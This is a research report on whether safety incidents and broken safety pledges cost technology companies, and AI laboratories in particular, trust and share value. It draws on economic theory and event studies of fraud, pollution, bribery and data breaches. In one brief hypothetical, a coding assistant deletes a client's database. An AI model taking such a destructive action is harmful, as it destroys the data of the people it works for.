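# Do safety incidents and broken pledges change trust in technology companies?

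## How loss of trust could discipline a company

Reputational discipline is pressure on a company to behave well because it would lose business if people trusted it less. A restaurant that makes a diner ill will lose customers, in addition to any damages a court orders it to pay. The same pressure may work on a technology company after its product causes harm or its managers break a public promise, but that depends on how customers, investors, employees and governments respond, and these groups may respond differently.

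The question matters for AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their safety commitments began as voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists the main ones as the commitments made at the White House in July 2023, those made at the AI safety summit in Seoul, and the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote for themselves. The companies can revise these on their own, and when one laboratory lowers its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow. Compliance has been uneven. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the 2023 commitments, credited only five with reporting safety evaluations, and calls for public verification of future pledges.

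A safety pledge of this kind is a public commitment to limit or test what a company builds, made when no law required it. *The future of financial fraud* (Karpoff, 2020) names three forces that let people trust those they trade with: the law, the business that a cheat stands to lose, and the personal morals of the people in charge. The law does little to enforce a voluntary pledge, and outsiders cannot observe managers' morals, so much of the pressure to keep the pledge has to come from the threat of lost business.

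### Trust, reputation and the people a company can harm

Trusting a company means dealing with it without checking everything it claims. In everyday speech, a company's reputation is what people think of it, but economists use the word more narrowly. Karpoff defines reputation as the present value of the cash flows that a company earns by performing as promised. These include the higher prices that customers pay because they expect good quality and the cheaper capital that investors provide because they believe the accounts. Reputation in this sense is an asset that a company can lose, and outsiders can try to measure the loss. People may also come to dislike a company without reducing its reputation in this sense, as long as they keep buying at the same price.

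In this report, a counterparty is anyone who deals with the company as a customer, supplier, employee, lender or investor. A third party is someone the company harms but has no dealings with. A person who follows a chatbot's wrong medical advice is a counterparty of the chatbot's maker. If criminals use the same chatbot to hack a hospital that has no dealings with the maker, the hospital is a third party.

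### From an incident to changed conduct

A safety incident is an event in which a company's product or system caused harm, or came close to it, and which became public. For such an event to make the company behave better, a whole chain has to hold:

1. The incident becomes known.
2. People blame the company for it, rather than the user, a supplier or bad luck.
3. They trust the company less.
4. They change how they deal with it: they leave, pay less, demand guarantees or refuse to work there.
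5. The company loses more in this way than it gained from the misconduct.
6. Its managers notice, connect the loss with what they did, and change their conduct.

Any of these links can fail, including publicity. Somebody has to find out what a company did, which costs money, and the public has to be able to rely on the report. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, simulated a market of AI developers and users to test whether press coverage alone could make developers build safely. Developers build either safely, at extra cost, or unsafely. Users adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a careless news source that is right half the time, or pay for a careful one. Safe development survived only when the careful source was accurate enough and neither its reports nor safety cost too much.

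Suppose every user in the model follows a source that is right with probability q. A safe developer then earns a share q of the possible revenue and pays for safety, while an unsafe one earns 1 − q and pays nothing for safety. Safety is the more profitable choice only if it costs less than (2q − 1) times the possible revenue. At 90% accuracy a developer can afford to spend up to four fifths of the possible revenue on safety, at 60% only one fifth, and at 50% nothing. But once nearly all products are safe, each user gains by adopting everything and no longer paying for the careful reports that kept the products safe.

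When buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and the firm responsible bears only part of the cost. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects something similar if AI causes a disaster on the scale of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The public would turn against all the laboratories, so a careless one can benefit from the reputation of careful ones. The nuclear case is also somewhat encouraging, because American plant owners concluded that an accident at any one plant would hurt them all and, after a long effort, built an unusually effective system for policing themselves, though federal regulators backed it.

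People may lose trust in a company but keep using its product because they have no good alternative or because everyone they know uses it. Trout thinks managers at fast-growing start-ups probably put short-term revenue ahead of long-term safety. If so, a loss of trust that arrives in five years will hardly affect this year's decisions.

Sometimes managers do respond quickly. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite three cases. Google adjusted its AI search summaries in 2024 after one of them advised putting glue on pizza. Apple apologised and asked users for permission after the *Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to recordings from its voice assistant, Siri. OpenAI dropped contract clauses that stopped departing staff from criticising it, after the news site Vox exposed them. Publicity led to a change in conduct each time, but the reason is less clear. Managers may have feared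 losing customers or staff, or they may just have been embarrassed. The remedies were also cheap compared with, say, delaying a new model by six months.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different links. A fall in the share price reflects all the losses investors expect, including fines. Surveys measure how much people say they trust a company, which may be a poor guide to what they do. Experiments let researchers control what participants read and so separate blame from other influences, but the participants have little at stake. Usage records show whether people left but seldom show why. Testing the last link requires looking at the company's own later decisions.

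### The arithmetic of keeping a promise

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out what the fifth link requires. They imagined a market without courts to enforce promises, in which managers care only about wealth. Buyers discover a product's quality only after paying for it, but they freely tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them. This threat keeps the firm honest only if it earns a continuing premium that it would lose by cheating, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money" paid by consumers. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making an honest product, the firm earns no profit from future customers, so it gives up nothing by losing them and will always cheat.

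The economist Carl Shapiro derived a formula for the premium. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), the published article, treats the premium both as a deterrent to cheating and as a return on the cost of building a reputation. The algebra is easiest to follow in an earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980). A firm with a good reputation can maintain its quality, or it can make the worst product the law allows, sell it once at the price of the good one, and leave the market. Suppose the good product costs $80 to make and the bad one $50, and the firm discounts future profits at 10% a period. Cheating saves the firm $30 once, while maintaining quality earns it the premium every period. The two choices are equally profitable when the premium is 10% of $30, or $3, so the price has to be at least $83.

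The same comparison works for promises of other kinds, once it allows for the chance that nobody finds out and for customers who stay anyway. A company that cares only about profit keeps its promise if

**p × s × R / r ≥ G**

Here R is the yearly profit that depends on trust, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the company marks down future money. R / r is the value today of receiving R every year forever. p is the chance of detection, s is the share of the trust-dependent profit that the company loses if it is detected, and G is the one-time gain from cheating. In Klein and Leffler's model, p and s both equal 1. Karpoff points out that the certainty of detection is an assumption, which a reader can relax.

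Suppose a company earns $100 million a year that depends on trust, discounts future profit at 10% a year, and could gain $300 million by skipping safety tests that it has promised to run. Its trust-dependent profit is worth $1 billion today, so the chance of detection (p) times the share of that profit lost if caught (s) must reach 0.3 for the expected loss to match the gain. A 60% chance of detection and a loss of half the profit would just reach that threshold. If the chance of detection is only 20%, the company would still expect to gain by skipping the tests, even if being caught meant losing all of that profit.

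At a discount rate of 50%, the same $100 million a year is worth only $200 million today. The company would come out $100 million ahead by cheating, even if it were certain to be caught and lost all its trust-dependent profit. With these figures, reputation cannot deter cheating once the discount rate exceeds one third.

A rate of 50% is more plausible for a firm that fears being overtaken than for one whose r is only the cost of borrowing, because the risk of losing the market adds to the rate. If investors want a 10% annual return and rivals displace such firms at a yearly rate of 40%, r is 50%. Klein and Leffler treat the extreme case in a footnote, where everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale. No premium can keep the firm honest in that sale, and buyers foresee this and pay only for minimum quality. The sale before it then becomes the last one that counts, and the same reasoning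 applies to each earlier sale. Reputation keeps some force if the end is uncertain. Trout's description of AI start-ups is uncomfortably close to the 50% example, since they spend far more than they earn and fear falling behind competitors more vividly than they fear a rare disaster. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, which calls for some caution, though the reasoning does not depend on that interest.

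Shapiro's working paper gives other reasons why r may be large in effect. Buyers may be slow to notice poor quality or to revise a good opinion, or they may buy so rarely that punishment comes late. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of a quality that remains hard to judge even after purchase. If the true quality shows only one time in four, the premium needed to keep the seller honest is four times as large. An earlier article, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982), concludes more generally that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

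Expected growth strengthens a firm's incentive to keep its promises. Klein and Leffler note that a firm expecting rising demand needs a smaller premium because it has more future business to lose. If trust-dependent profit R grows at a rate g, its present value is R / (r − g). With r at 50% and growth of 20% a year, the company in the illustration has about $333 million at stake. That can make keeping its promise worthwhile again, but only if p × s is at least 0.9. Growth matters for AI laboratories because most of their value comes from profits that investors expect later. Trout puts OpenAI's 2025 valuation at about 75 times its last annual revenue and Anthropic's at about 30 times. The prospect of losing that value could strongly deter them from breaking promises, but only to the extent that the expected profits depend on trust. A laboratory that expects to win the market by having the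 best model may think that little of its future revenue depends on trust.

Competition affects R directly. Trout's review of economic theory finds that reputation does less to keep products safe as competitors multiply or their products become more alike, as one would expect if competition reduces the premium. Klein and Leffler add that the mechanism is unlikely to work where a cheating firm can expand its sales at little extra cost, because G then grows with each customer the firm reaches before they hear the bad news. Software fits this description better than most goods sold in 1981, when Klein and Leffler published their paper.

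### Who reacts, and to what

Fines and damages, where the law provides for them, add to the left side of the inequality. The rest of that side depends on the company's counterparties, who have reason to react mainly when they are hurt themselves. Trout separates accidents that injure a product's buyers from accidents that injure outsiders, of which pollution is the standard example. A laboratory whose model invents facts loses customers to one whose model does not, so competition rewards that kind of safety. Work to prevent a rare catastrophe wins few customers, and much of the harm would fall on people who never chose the product. In that case s is close to zero however large the harm, and research on company misconduct has repeatedly found that harming outsiders does little damage to a firm's reputation.

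The effect of lost trust also depends on who reacts. Individual users are numerous, but each has little information or influence. Business customers bring larger contracts and can ask for evidence, although even they struggle to assess a complex system that changes every few months. Investors have particular influence over laboratories that run at a loss, because these need new capital to survive. Investors' distrust would raise a laboratory's financing costs long before it showed in sales. Employees can leave or refuse to join, and because they know what happens inside the company, they can also help everyone else detect problems. Governments buy AI systems, but they can also write rules that bind a company whether or not its customers care. These reactions may depend on one another. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) describes earlier modelling in which developers built safely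 only if users made their trust depend on how effective the regulators were. Companies may also court some groups and neglect others. *Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) examines which groups react to data breaches and other damaging events, and how firms tailor their efforts to repair their reputations to those groups.

People also learn different things from an incident and from a broken pledge. An incident is evidence about a company's competence or care. The company may have tried hard and failed, and it can respond with a better product. A broken pledge is evidence about honesty or resolve, because the company either never meant its promise or gave way under pressure. If a laboratory promises to test each model for dangerous abilities before release but tests one only afterwards, the public has reason to trust its next promise less, even if the model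 turns out to be harmless. A single event can be both an incident and a broken pledge, as when a model causes harm that the skipped test would have caught.

Incidents tend to have victims, who complain and whom journalists can interview, whereas a company that breaks a pledge by quietly doing less testing than it promised may go undetected for years. If the company instead publishes a weaker policy to replace a stronger one, it breaks its pledge publicly, so p is 1 and the outcome depends on whether anyone deals with the company differently. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers know the firm's costs, foresee when it will cheat, and refuse beforehand to pay for a promise that the firm has no reason to keep. Similarly, if users and investors never believed a laboratory's pledge, breaking it will do the laboratory very little harm. A flat share price or a steady count of users afterwards could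 therefore mean either that people forgave the breach or that they had expected it.

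## Share prices after misconduct in other industries

The largest body of evidence on what misconduct costs a company comes from the stock market. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so it should fall as soon as news of misconduct makes them think customers will leave or lenders will charge more. Since the early 1980s, economists have used this idea to study fraud, product recalls, air crashes, pollution and false advertising. The industries studied differ from AI in many ways, but the research covers hundreds of companies, enough to compare those that harmed their customers with those that harmed strangers.

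### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moved around a piece of news, beyond what the market's own movement explains. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used the standard version to study British financial companies and other listed firms that regulators had punished. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the share's normal relation to the market. Armour and colleagues took 260 trading days before the news and fitted the line R = α + β × M. R is the share's return on a given day, M is the market's return, α is the share's own average drift, and β is how strongly the share follows the market.
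2. For each day around the news, subtract the return that the line predicts from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
3. Add up the abnormal returns over a short window, here from the day before the news to the day after. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return.
4. Convert the sum into money and subtract any fines and compensation. The remainder is the reputational loss.

Suppose a company is worth £10 billion, with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day a regulator fines it, the market rises by 1%, so its shares should rise by 1.2%. They fall by 1.3% instead, an abnormal return of −2.5%. If the days before and after add another −0.5%, the cumulative abnormal return is −3%, and shareholders have lost £300 million. Subtracting a £20 million fine and £30 million in compensation leaves a reputational loss of £250 million. A single case is weak evidence because shares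 often move by a percent or two for unrelated reasons, so researchers average over many companies to cancel out most of those movements.

The method can go wrong in several ways. If news leaks early, part of the fall happens before the window opens. If the company reports poor sales in the same week, the two effects mix. American cases are especially hard to measure because the investigation, verdict, fine and private lawsuits can reach the market on separate dates over several years, and at each date investors have to guess what is still to come. Reputational loss is also calculated as a residual, so every error affects it. If investors expect a larger fine than the company eventually pays, the difference is counted as lost reputation.

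Even a perfect event study would measure only what investors expect. Investors may wrongly predict that customers will leave, and a three-day window is too short to show the mistake.

### Forty British cases

Between 2001 and January 2011, Britain's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until they had finished it, then published the finding and the penalty in one statement. Private lawsuits rarely followed, so investors learned nearly everything at once. Armour and colleagues collected all 341 announcements from the period and kept the 83 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They reduced these to 40 by dropping 28 cases that had already become public, seven in which the compensation amount was unknown, three in which the company had changed hands and five in which other news about the company came out within a day.

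In 26 of these, the company had harmed customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage products or by telling shareholders bad news late. In the other 14, the harm fell on third parties. For example, banks had neglected checks against money laundering or failed to report share trades properly.

| Averages, as % of the company's market value | Three-day abnormal return | Fine | Compensation | Change in value left after payments |
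|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −2.31 |
| Third parties harmed (14 cases) | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0 | +0.43 |
| All 40 cases | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.41 |

The two positive figures for third-party cases are not statistically significant, so they are best read as no reaction. When the victims were customers or investors, the fall in share price was statistically significant and did not reverse over the next ten trading days. Fines cannot explain the difference, because companies that harmed third parties paid slightly larger fines relative to their value.

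Armour and colleagues report that reputational losses are nearly nine times the size of fines. They divide the average reputational loss of 1.41% by the average fine of 0.15%. Companies also had to pay compensation, and including it lowers the ratio to about five. The paper's conclusion applies the figure of nine to fines and compensation combined, which its table does not support. Both ratios are high partly because the payments were small, with the median company paying 0.01% of its market value.

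Larger companies lost a smaller proportion of their value. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors already know more about a large firm, so they learn less from a regulator's statement. Another likely reason is that many cases concerned one subsidiary of a big group. When the regulator fined HFC Bank over its sale of loan insurance, only the shares of its parent, HSBC, could react, and HFC was a small part of HSBC's business. However, the size effect disappears in some versions of the analysis.

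Part of the residual might be lost profits from the misconduct itself rather than damage to reputation. A company that stops mis-selling insurance loses the profits from mis-selling, even if every customer still trusts it. To check this, Armour and colleagues compared misconduct that had clearly raised profits with misconduct that had not, such as careless handling of customers' data. They found no difference in the losses. With only 26 cases, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, but lost profits would also not easily explain why the market ignored harm to third parties.

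### Fraud against investors and damage to the environment

The losses are far larger when a company has lied in its accounts. Investors then also correct their estimate of what the company is worth, so an event study has to subtract both that correction and the legal penalties to isolate the loss of reputation. Karpoff's review of financial fraud gives the example of Xerox, which lost about $5 billion in market value as its misreporting came to light. The correction to honest accounts was $1.139 billion of this, and legal penalties were $0.523 billion. The remaining $3.3 billion or so, two thirds of the total, was lost reputation.

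Xerox was typical in this respect. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 American enforcement actions for false accounts that began between 1978 and 2002. Because announcements in American cases are spread over several dates, they added up the share-price reactions to all the announcements in each case. The average company lost 38% of its market value. Correcting the accounts made up 24.5% of that loss, legal penalties 8.8% and lost reputation 66.6%. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 was due to lost reputation.

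The loss was larger at firms that relied more on implicit contracts, which are understandings no court would enforce, such as a customer's belief that the maker will still support a product in five years. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts this, because these firms have more business that depends on trust.

Whether losses of this size deter fraud depends on the chance of detection, the term p in the promise-keeping inequality. Karpoff and colleagues compared the number of enforcement actions with the number of companies that had to restate their accounts, and roughly estimated this chance at 40%, or 80% if half the restatements were innocent. Other evidence suggests a much lower figure. Armour, Mayer and Polo's VoxEU column, *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, cites an estimate that about 15% of companies commit fraud in any given year. In the United States,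 an average of 0.32% of listed firms a year faced enforcement action for false accounts. Even if every fraud lasted five years, only about one in ten would end in enforcement action. The two figures may rest on different definitions of fraud, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the 40%.

The results for pollution are very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when news of a violation broke, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so companies lost little beyond the penalties themselves. Their value fell further when the penalty was larger, as would be expected if investors were mainly estimating the legal costs.

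Mirova, an asset manager, summarizes the same study in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. The sample held 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and shares fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when the press first reported an allegation. In cases that a newspaper first reported before the settlement, reputation accounted for roughly a fifth of the loss, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. There may be a modest reputational penalty, but it is far smaller than the two thirds in accounting fraud.

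Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and also found no significant reputational penalty. Wehrly had worked on the original study, so the check was not fully independent. When the three researchers applied the same method to more recent violations, they again found no significant reputational penalty, and share prices fell less. Fines had risen in dollars but had shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them. If reputational losses add little to those fines, the total deterrent is getting weaker.

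### Why the victim's identity matters

Customers punish a company mainly to protect themselves. Someone whose bank sold them an unsuitable mortgage product has reason to doubt the bank's next product and can go elsewhere. Other customers also become wary, as do investors who have relied on false accounts, and this doesn't require anyone to organise a boycott or care about justice.

*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier study of 283 violations, gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they can't take their business elsewhere because they buy nothing from the company. The company's customers could, but the metal plating is as good as before, and a customer who left would have to find another supplier while the fishermen got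 the benefit.

The same paper gives several reasons this account might be too simple. Customers and employees may care about the environment and demand better terms from a polluter. A waste company with a bad record may struggle to find a town that will accept its next incinerator. Customers may also treat a violation as evidence of the company's character, and suspect a firm caught falsifying pollution records of falsifying its quality tests too. If investors had expected much of this, polluters' shares would have fallen by clearly more than their legal costs, but on average they did not.

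The argument depends on whether people can avoid the harm by ending their own dealings with the company, so it can hold even when the victims are customers. An electroplater's customers may live downstream and suffer from its pollution. If one of them changes supplier, the river is hardly any cleaner, so that customer gains almost nothing by leaving.

### Testing the pattern

The British comparison rests on only 14 third-party cases. Half were failures to report transactions correctly, which have no individual victim for newspapers to write about. The market may have ignored them because they looked like paperwork rather than because the harm fell on outsiders. Third-party misconduct still produced no reaction when Armour and colleagues restored most of the cases they had discarded, which gives some reassurance. But the average fall for harm to customers and investors shrank from 2.62% to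 1.32% in the broadest sample of 80 cases, and was no longer significant in one of the two statistical tests. The extra cases may have been noisier, as Armour and colleagues had expected when they removed them, or the first estimate may have been too high.

A wider review of the research gives more reason to suspect that estimates are too high. In *Financial crime and punishment*, De Batz and Kočenda (2024) combined 480 estimates from 111 studies of how markets react to financial crime. They concluded that the literature exaggerates the average fall more than threefold, because studies that find a large drop are more likely to be published. Dividing the British figure of 2.62% by three would leave 0.87%, and subtracting fines and compensation would leave a reputational loss of about 0.6%. An average correction for a whole literature may not fit any one study, and the British researchers published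 their null result for third parties alongside the 2.62% figure. Still, the direction of the effect seems better established than its size.

The finding that share prices fall sharply after accounting fraud probably holds despite this criticism. The American sample covered every enforcement action of its kind, and even a third of a 38% fall would be severe. The working paper by de Batz and Kočenda also reports that share prices fall particularly sharply after accounting fraud, mere allegations, and crimes in common-law countries such as the United States.

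Bribery is the main disputed case. A company that bribes a foreign official to win a contract mostly harms the country's taxpayers and rival bidders, so the pattern predicts little reputational loss. *Foreign Bribery*, by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, used all 143 American enforcement actions against listed companies and concluded that bribery made money for shareholders on average, even after penalties, unless the managers had also falsified the accounts. An earlier version, *The impacts of anti-bribery enforcement actions on targeted firms*, estimated that the reputational loss was close to zero for bribery alone but large for bribery combined with financial fraud.

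Sampath, Gardberg and Rahman (2018), in *Corporate Reputation's Invisible Hand*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied bribery investigations from 1978 to 2010 and attributed 81.8% of the lost share value to reputation. The two teams may disagree because they subtracted different losses before attributing the rest to reputation. Sampath and co-authors subtracted only regulatory penalties and class-action settlements, so losses from correcting a company's accounts, or from contracts it can no longer win without bribes, would count as reputational. Karpoff and colleagues separated bribery from accounting fraud, which seems the better way to test whether companies lose business when they harm outsiders. But 81.8% is too large a share to dismiss because of a difference in method, and bribery supports the pattern less strongly than pollution does.

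Buyers' consciences may also matter more at some companies than at others. In *Shame on who?*, Nardella, Brammer and Surdu (2020) found that firms with the best record of social responsibility lost standing when a court confirmed that they were at fault. They studied reputation, which need not affect profits, but share prices show a similar pattern for greenwashing, or false claims of environmental virtue. In Eco-Business' *‘Boys will be boys’*, researchers report that markets penalised companies for greenwashing unless investors already regarded them as big polluters. A company that sells itself as green, unlike a known polluter, has customers who paid partly for that promise, so the lie cheats them even though the pollution harms others. Some harm to third parties thus also becomes harm to counterparties, but only at companies that had won over conscience-driven buyers.

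Mirova points out that the original pollution data end before social media and sustainable investing became common. Both could have made outsiders' complaints more costly for companies, but Brady and colleagues' study of newer violations is the best evidence that, on average, they have not.

### When rivals pay as well

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. The pollution harmed the public, but Volkswagen had also deceived its own buyers, who had paid for clean diesel cars and did not get them. The scandal is therefore a poor test of whether a company loses business when it harms only strangers.

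*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann et al., 2019) found that after the Volkswagen scandal, US sales of other German carmakers, including BMW and Mercedes-Benz, fell relative to those of carmakers from other countries. Some buyers switched to them from Volkswagen, but the damage to the shared reputation of German engineering outweighed this gain. Unlike the event studies, which measured investors' forecasts, this study measured purchases.

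This spillover reduces the cheating company's punishment, because its customers have less reason to switch to rivals they now also distrust. It also gives honest companies a reason to police the cheat, as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island.

### What the pattern predicts for AI

If AI companies follow the same pattern, their reputations should suffer when their products hurt users or customers. A coding assistant that deletes a client's database, or a chatbot that leaks private conversations, gives every other customer a reason to reconsider. The company's market value should fall by more than the total of any fines and compensation. False statements to investors about what a model can do should cause the largest falls, because they resemble accounting fraud.

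The loss could still be too small to change a decision. The British average of 2.31%, which is probably a little high, would cost a company worth $500 billion about $11.6 billion. Managers who expected to gain $15 billion by releasing a model six months early, without the promised tests, would still expect a net gain even if they were certain to be caught.

An AI company that harms outsiders will probably lose roughly what the law makes it pay. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the developer's other customers still have a model that writes good code, and investors will mostly care about who can sue. If nobody can, the predicted loss is close to zero. In a VoxEU column on finance, Armour, Mayer and Polo argued that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties, because the firm does not also suffer a reputational loss.

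A risk that falls on everyone, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, is like pollution in this respect. Users are among the potential victims, but cancelling a subscription doesn't make them safer. So a laboratory that breaks a pledge to test for such dangers should lose little business for that reason alone. This prediction would be wrong if business customers took the breach as a sign that the company also neglects the reliability they pay for, or if the laboratory had attracted its customers and staff by promising to be more careful than its competitors.

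## Share prices after data breaches and platform scandals

Researchers have studied data breaches more than any other kind of technology incident, partly because most American states require companies to notify residents whose data they have lost. Breaches also let researchers test whether the pattern from other industries holds for technology. If it does, shares should fall further when hackers take customers' card numbers than when they take only email addresses, because customers have more to fear from stolen card numbers.

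### When hackers take financial data

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, compared the two kinds of breach. Their sample, described in slides on the same study (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, 2020), covers 307 attacks on 224 listed American companies between 2005 and 2017. In every case outsiders broke in and took personal information, so the sample excludes breaches caused by lost laptops or careless employees.

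The researchers could measure the share-price reaction to 165 of these attacks. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.84%. It was −1.09% in the 118 cases where hackers took social security numbers or bank or card details. In the other 47, where they took data such as email addresses or medical records, it was −0.23%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The contrast is less firm than those two figures suggest, because the difference between the groups is not statistically significant over three days. It becomes significant after adjusting for each company's industry and the year of the attack, so the evidence favours the predicted pattern but is not conclusive. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, found a larger difference but had only 113 measurable attacks. In that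 version, companies that lost no financial data gained 0.73%, an unexpected result that disappeared as the sample grew.

Kamiya and colleagues reason that customers who already knew how likely an attack was would learn nothing when one happened. They would keep buying as before, and the company would lose only the direct costs of cleaning up. If shares fall by more than that, it implies people learned either that attacks were more likely than they had thought or that the company handles risks badly in general.

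The abnormal return of −1.09% is a much safer guide to the size of the effect than the $104 billion that shareholders lost in 75 attacks, because those 75 include only attacks after which the share price fell. If researchers picked 150 companies to which nothing had happened and kept the half whose shares fell that week, they would also find a large loss, with no costs to explain it. The recorded costs of investigation, repairs, lawsuits and fines in the 75 attacks came to little more than $1 billion, which would leave about 99% of the loss unexplained by direct costs. But cost figures existed for only 21 of the 75, and the calculation treats the rest as having cost nothing. Among those 21, the unexplained share was 93%, though they too include only attacks after which the share price fell.

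Hackers were inside the systems of the American retailer Target from 27 November to 15 December 2013, at the height of Christmas shopping, and took the personal information of almost 70 million customers. When Target disclosed the breach on 19 December, its shares fell by 2.2%, or about $890 million. It later reported $292 million in expenses from the breach and spent $100 million on better security. Subtracting both from the fall in market value leaves roughly $500 million that could count as reputational loss.

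Target's operating profit fell by $1.59 billion, or 28.6%, over the next four quarters, which was more than its market value fell on the day of the news. Investors may have underestimated how many shoppers would stay away. But Target was also losing heavily on a failing expansion into Canada, and a before-and-after comparison of one company cannot separate the two causes.

### How certain the average loss is

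Later studies have larger samples but reach different conclusions. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) examined 776 incidents at listed American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average company lost $309 million in market value on the day the news came out and $619 million over three days. Losses were larger when the attack was severe, when prominent outlets such as the *Financial Times* or CNN covered it, and when it was the company's first. Kamiya and colleagues instead found larger losses after a second attack within a year, though their estimate was imprecise.

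Average dollar losses can mislead because a 0.1% fall in the share price of a trillion-dollar company counts as a $1 billion loss. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) used newswire headlines to cover the same years and found a median loss of $123 million and total losses of $277 billion. The average fall was 0.89%, close to the 0.84% in the older data. The overall result was statistically significant under the usual test (p far below 0.01), but not after two corrections to that test.

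An invented example shows how. Suppose researchers examine 100 attacks and find that share prices fell by an average of 0.9% over three days. In ordinary times, each share strays from its expected path by about 3% over three days, up or down. If the 100 results are independent, most of those movements cancel out, and the average will typically be off by 3% divided by the square root of 100, or 0.3%. The 0.9% fall is three times that, and chance alone would produce an average so far from zero in fewer than one in 300 such studies.

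The first correction accounts for shares swinging more widely than usual when bad news arrives. If the typical swing around an attack is 4.5%, the average will typically be off by 0.45%, and chance alone would produce the result about once in 20 attempts.

The second correction allows for shares that move together. Hackers tend to attack similar companies, so an event unrelated to the attacks that lowers one company's share price may lower others too. Researchers therefore learn less from 100 attacks than they would from 100 separate experiments. Even a correlation of 0.05, where 1 means the shares move in step, raises the typical error to about 1.1%. With that error, luck alone would produce an average this far from zero about four times in ten.

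Neither correction changes the estimated fall of 0.9%, only how confidently we can say that it differs from zero. The second correction may be too severe. Victims' shares are exposed to the same shocks only if the attacks happen at about the same time, and Kamiya and colleagues found in their working paper that attacks were spread fairly evenly over most of the period they studied. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later version of the 2024 study, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues defend the correction by citing evidence that attacks also affect other firms. Kamiya and colleagues likewise found that shares of the victim's competitors fell by 0.37% over three days. These effects are a reason to expect some correlation, but it matters for the average mainly when several victims' windows overlap.

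The two sides agree more closely about which incidents hurt share prices. Celeny and colleagues found that data breaches cost companies 1.3% on average and that incidents at health companies cost 5.2%. They found no clear effect of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Losses therefore seem to depend on whether outsiders obtained people's information. The health result also suggests that Kamiya and colleagues should have divided financial from non-financial data slightly differently. They classed medical records as non-financial, but a patient may mind losing those more than a card number, which a bank can replace.

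Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, has required listed companies to report any cyber incident that a reasonable investor would consider important. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, collected the first 54 reports, from 36 companies. Share prices fell an average of 3.07% between the day before the report and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49% on average, while shares in larger companies rose 0.43%.

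Block did not subtract the market's overall movement from these price changes. Block also sorted companies by their value when the data were collected rather than before the incident, so a company whose shares collapsed afterwards was more likely to count as small. That sorting could explain some of the difference between small and large companies, but the difference is still consistent with the British finding that larger companies lose a smaller proportion of their value.

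### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal began around 2014, when a personality quiz on the site collected data about the people who took it and their Facebook friends. No hacking was involved. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher, shared the data with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook ordered the data destroyed in 2015 but later found that the firm had kept some of it. On 17 March 2018, the *New York Times* and the *Observer* of London reported that the data covered 50 million people. Facebook later raised the figure to as many as 87 million.

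| Date in 2018 | Event | Facebook's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Last close before the reports | $185.09 |
| Late March | Lowest point | $149.02 |
| 10 May | Shares pass their earlier level | $185.25 |
| 6 July | Record high | $203.64 |
| 26 July | Close after the second-quarter results | $176.26 |

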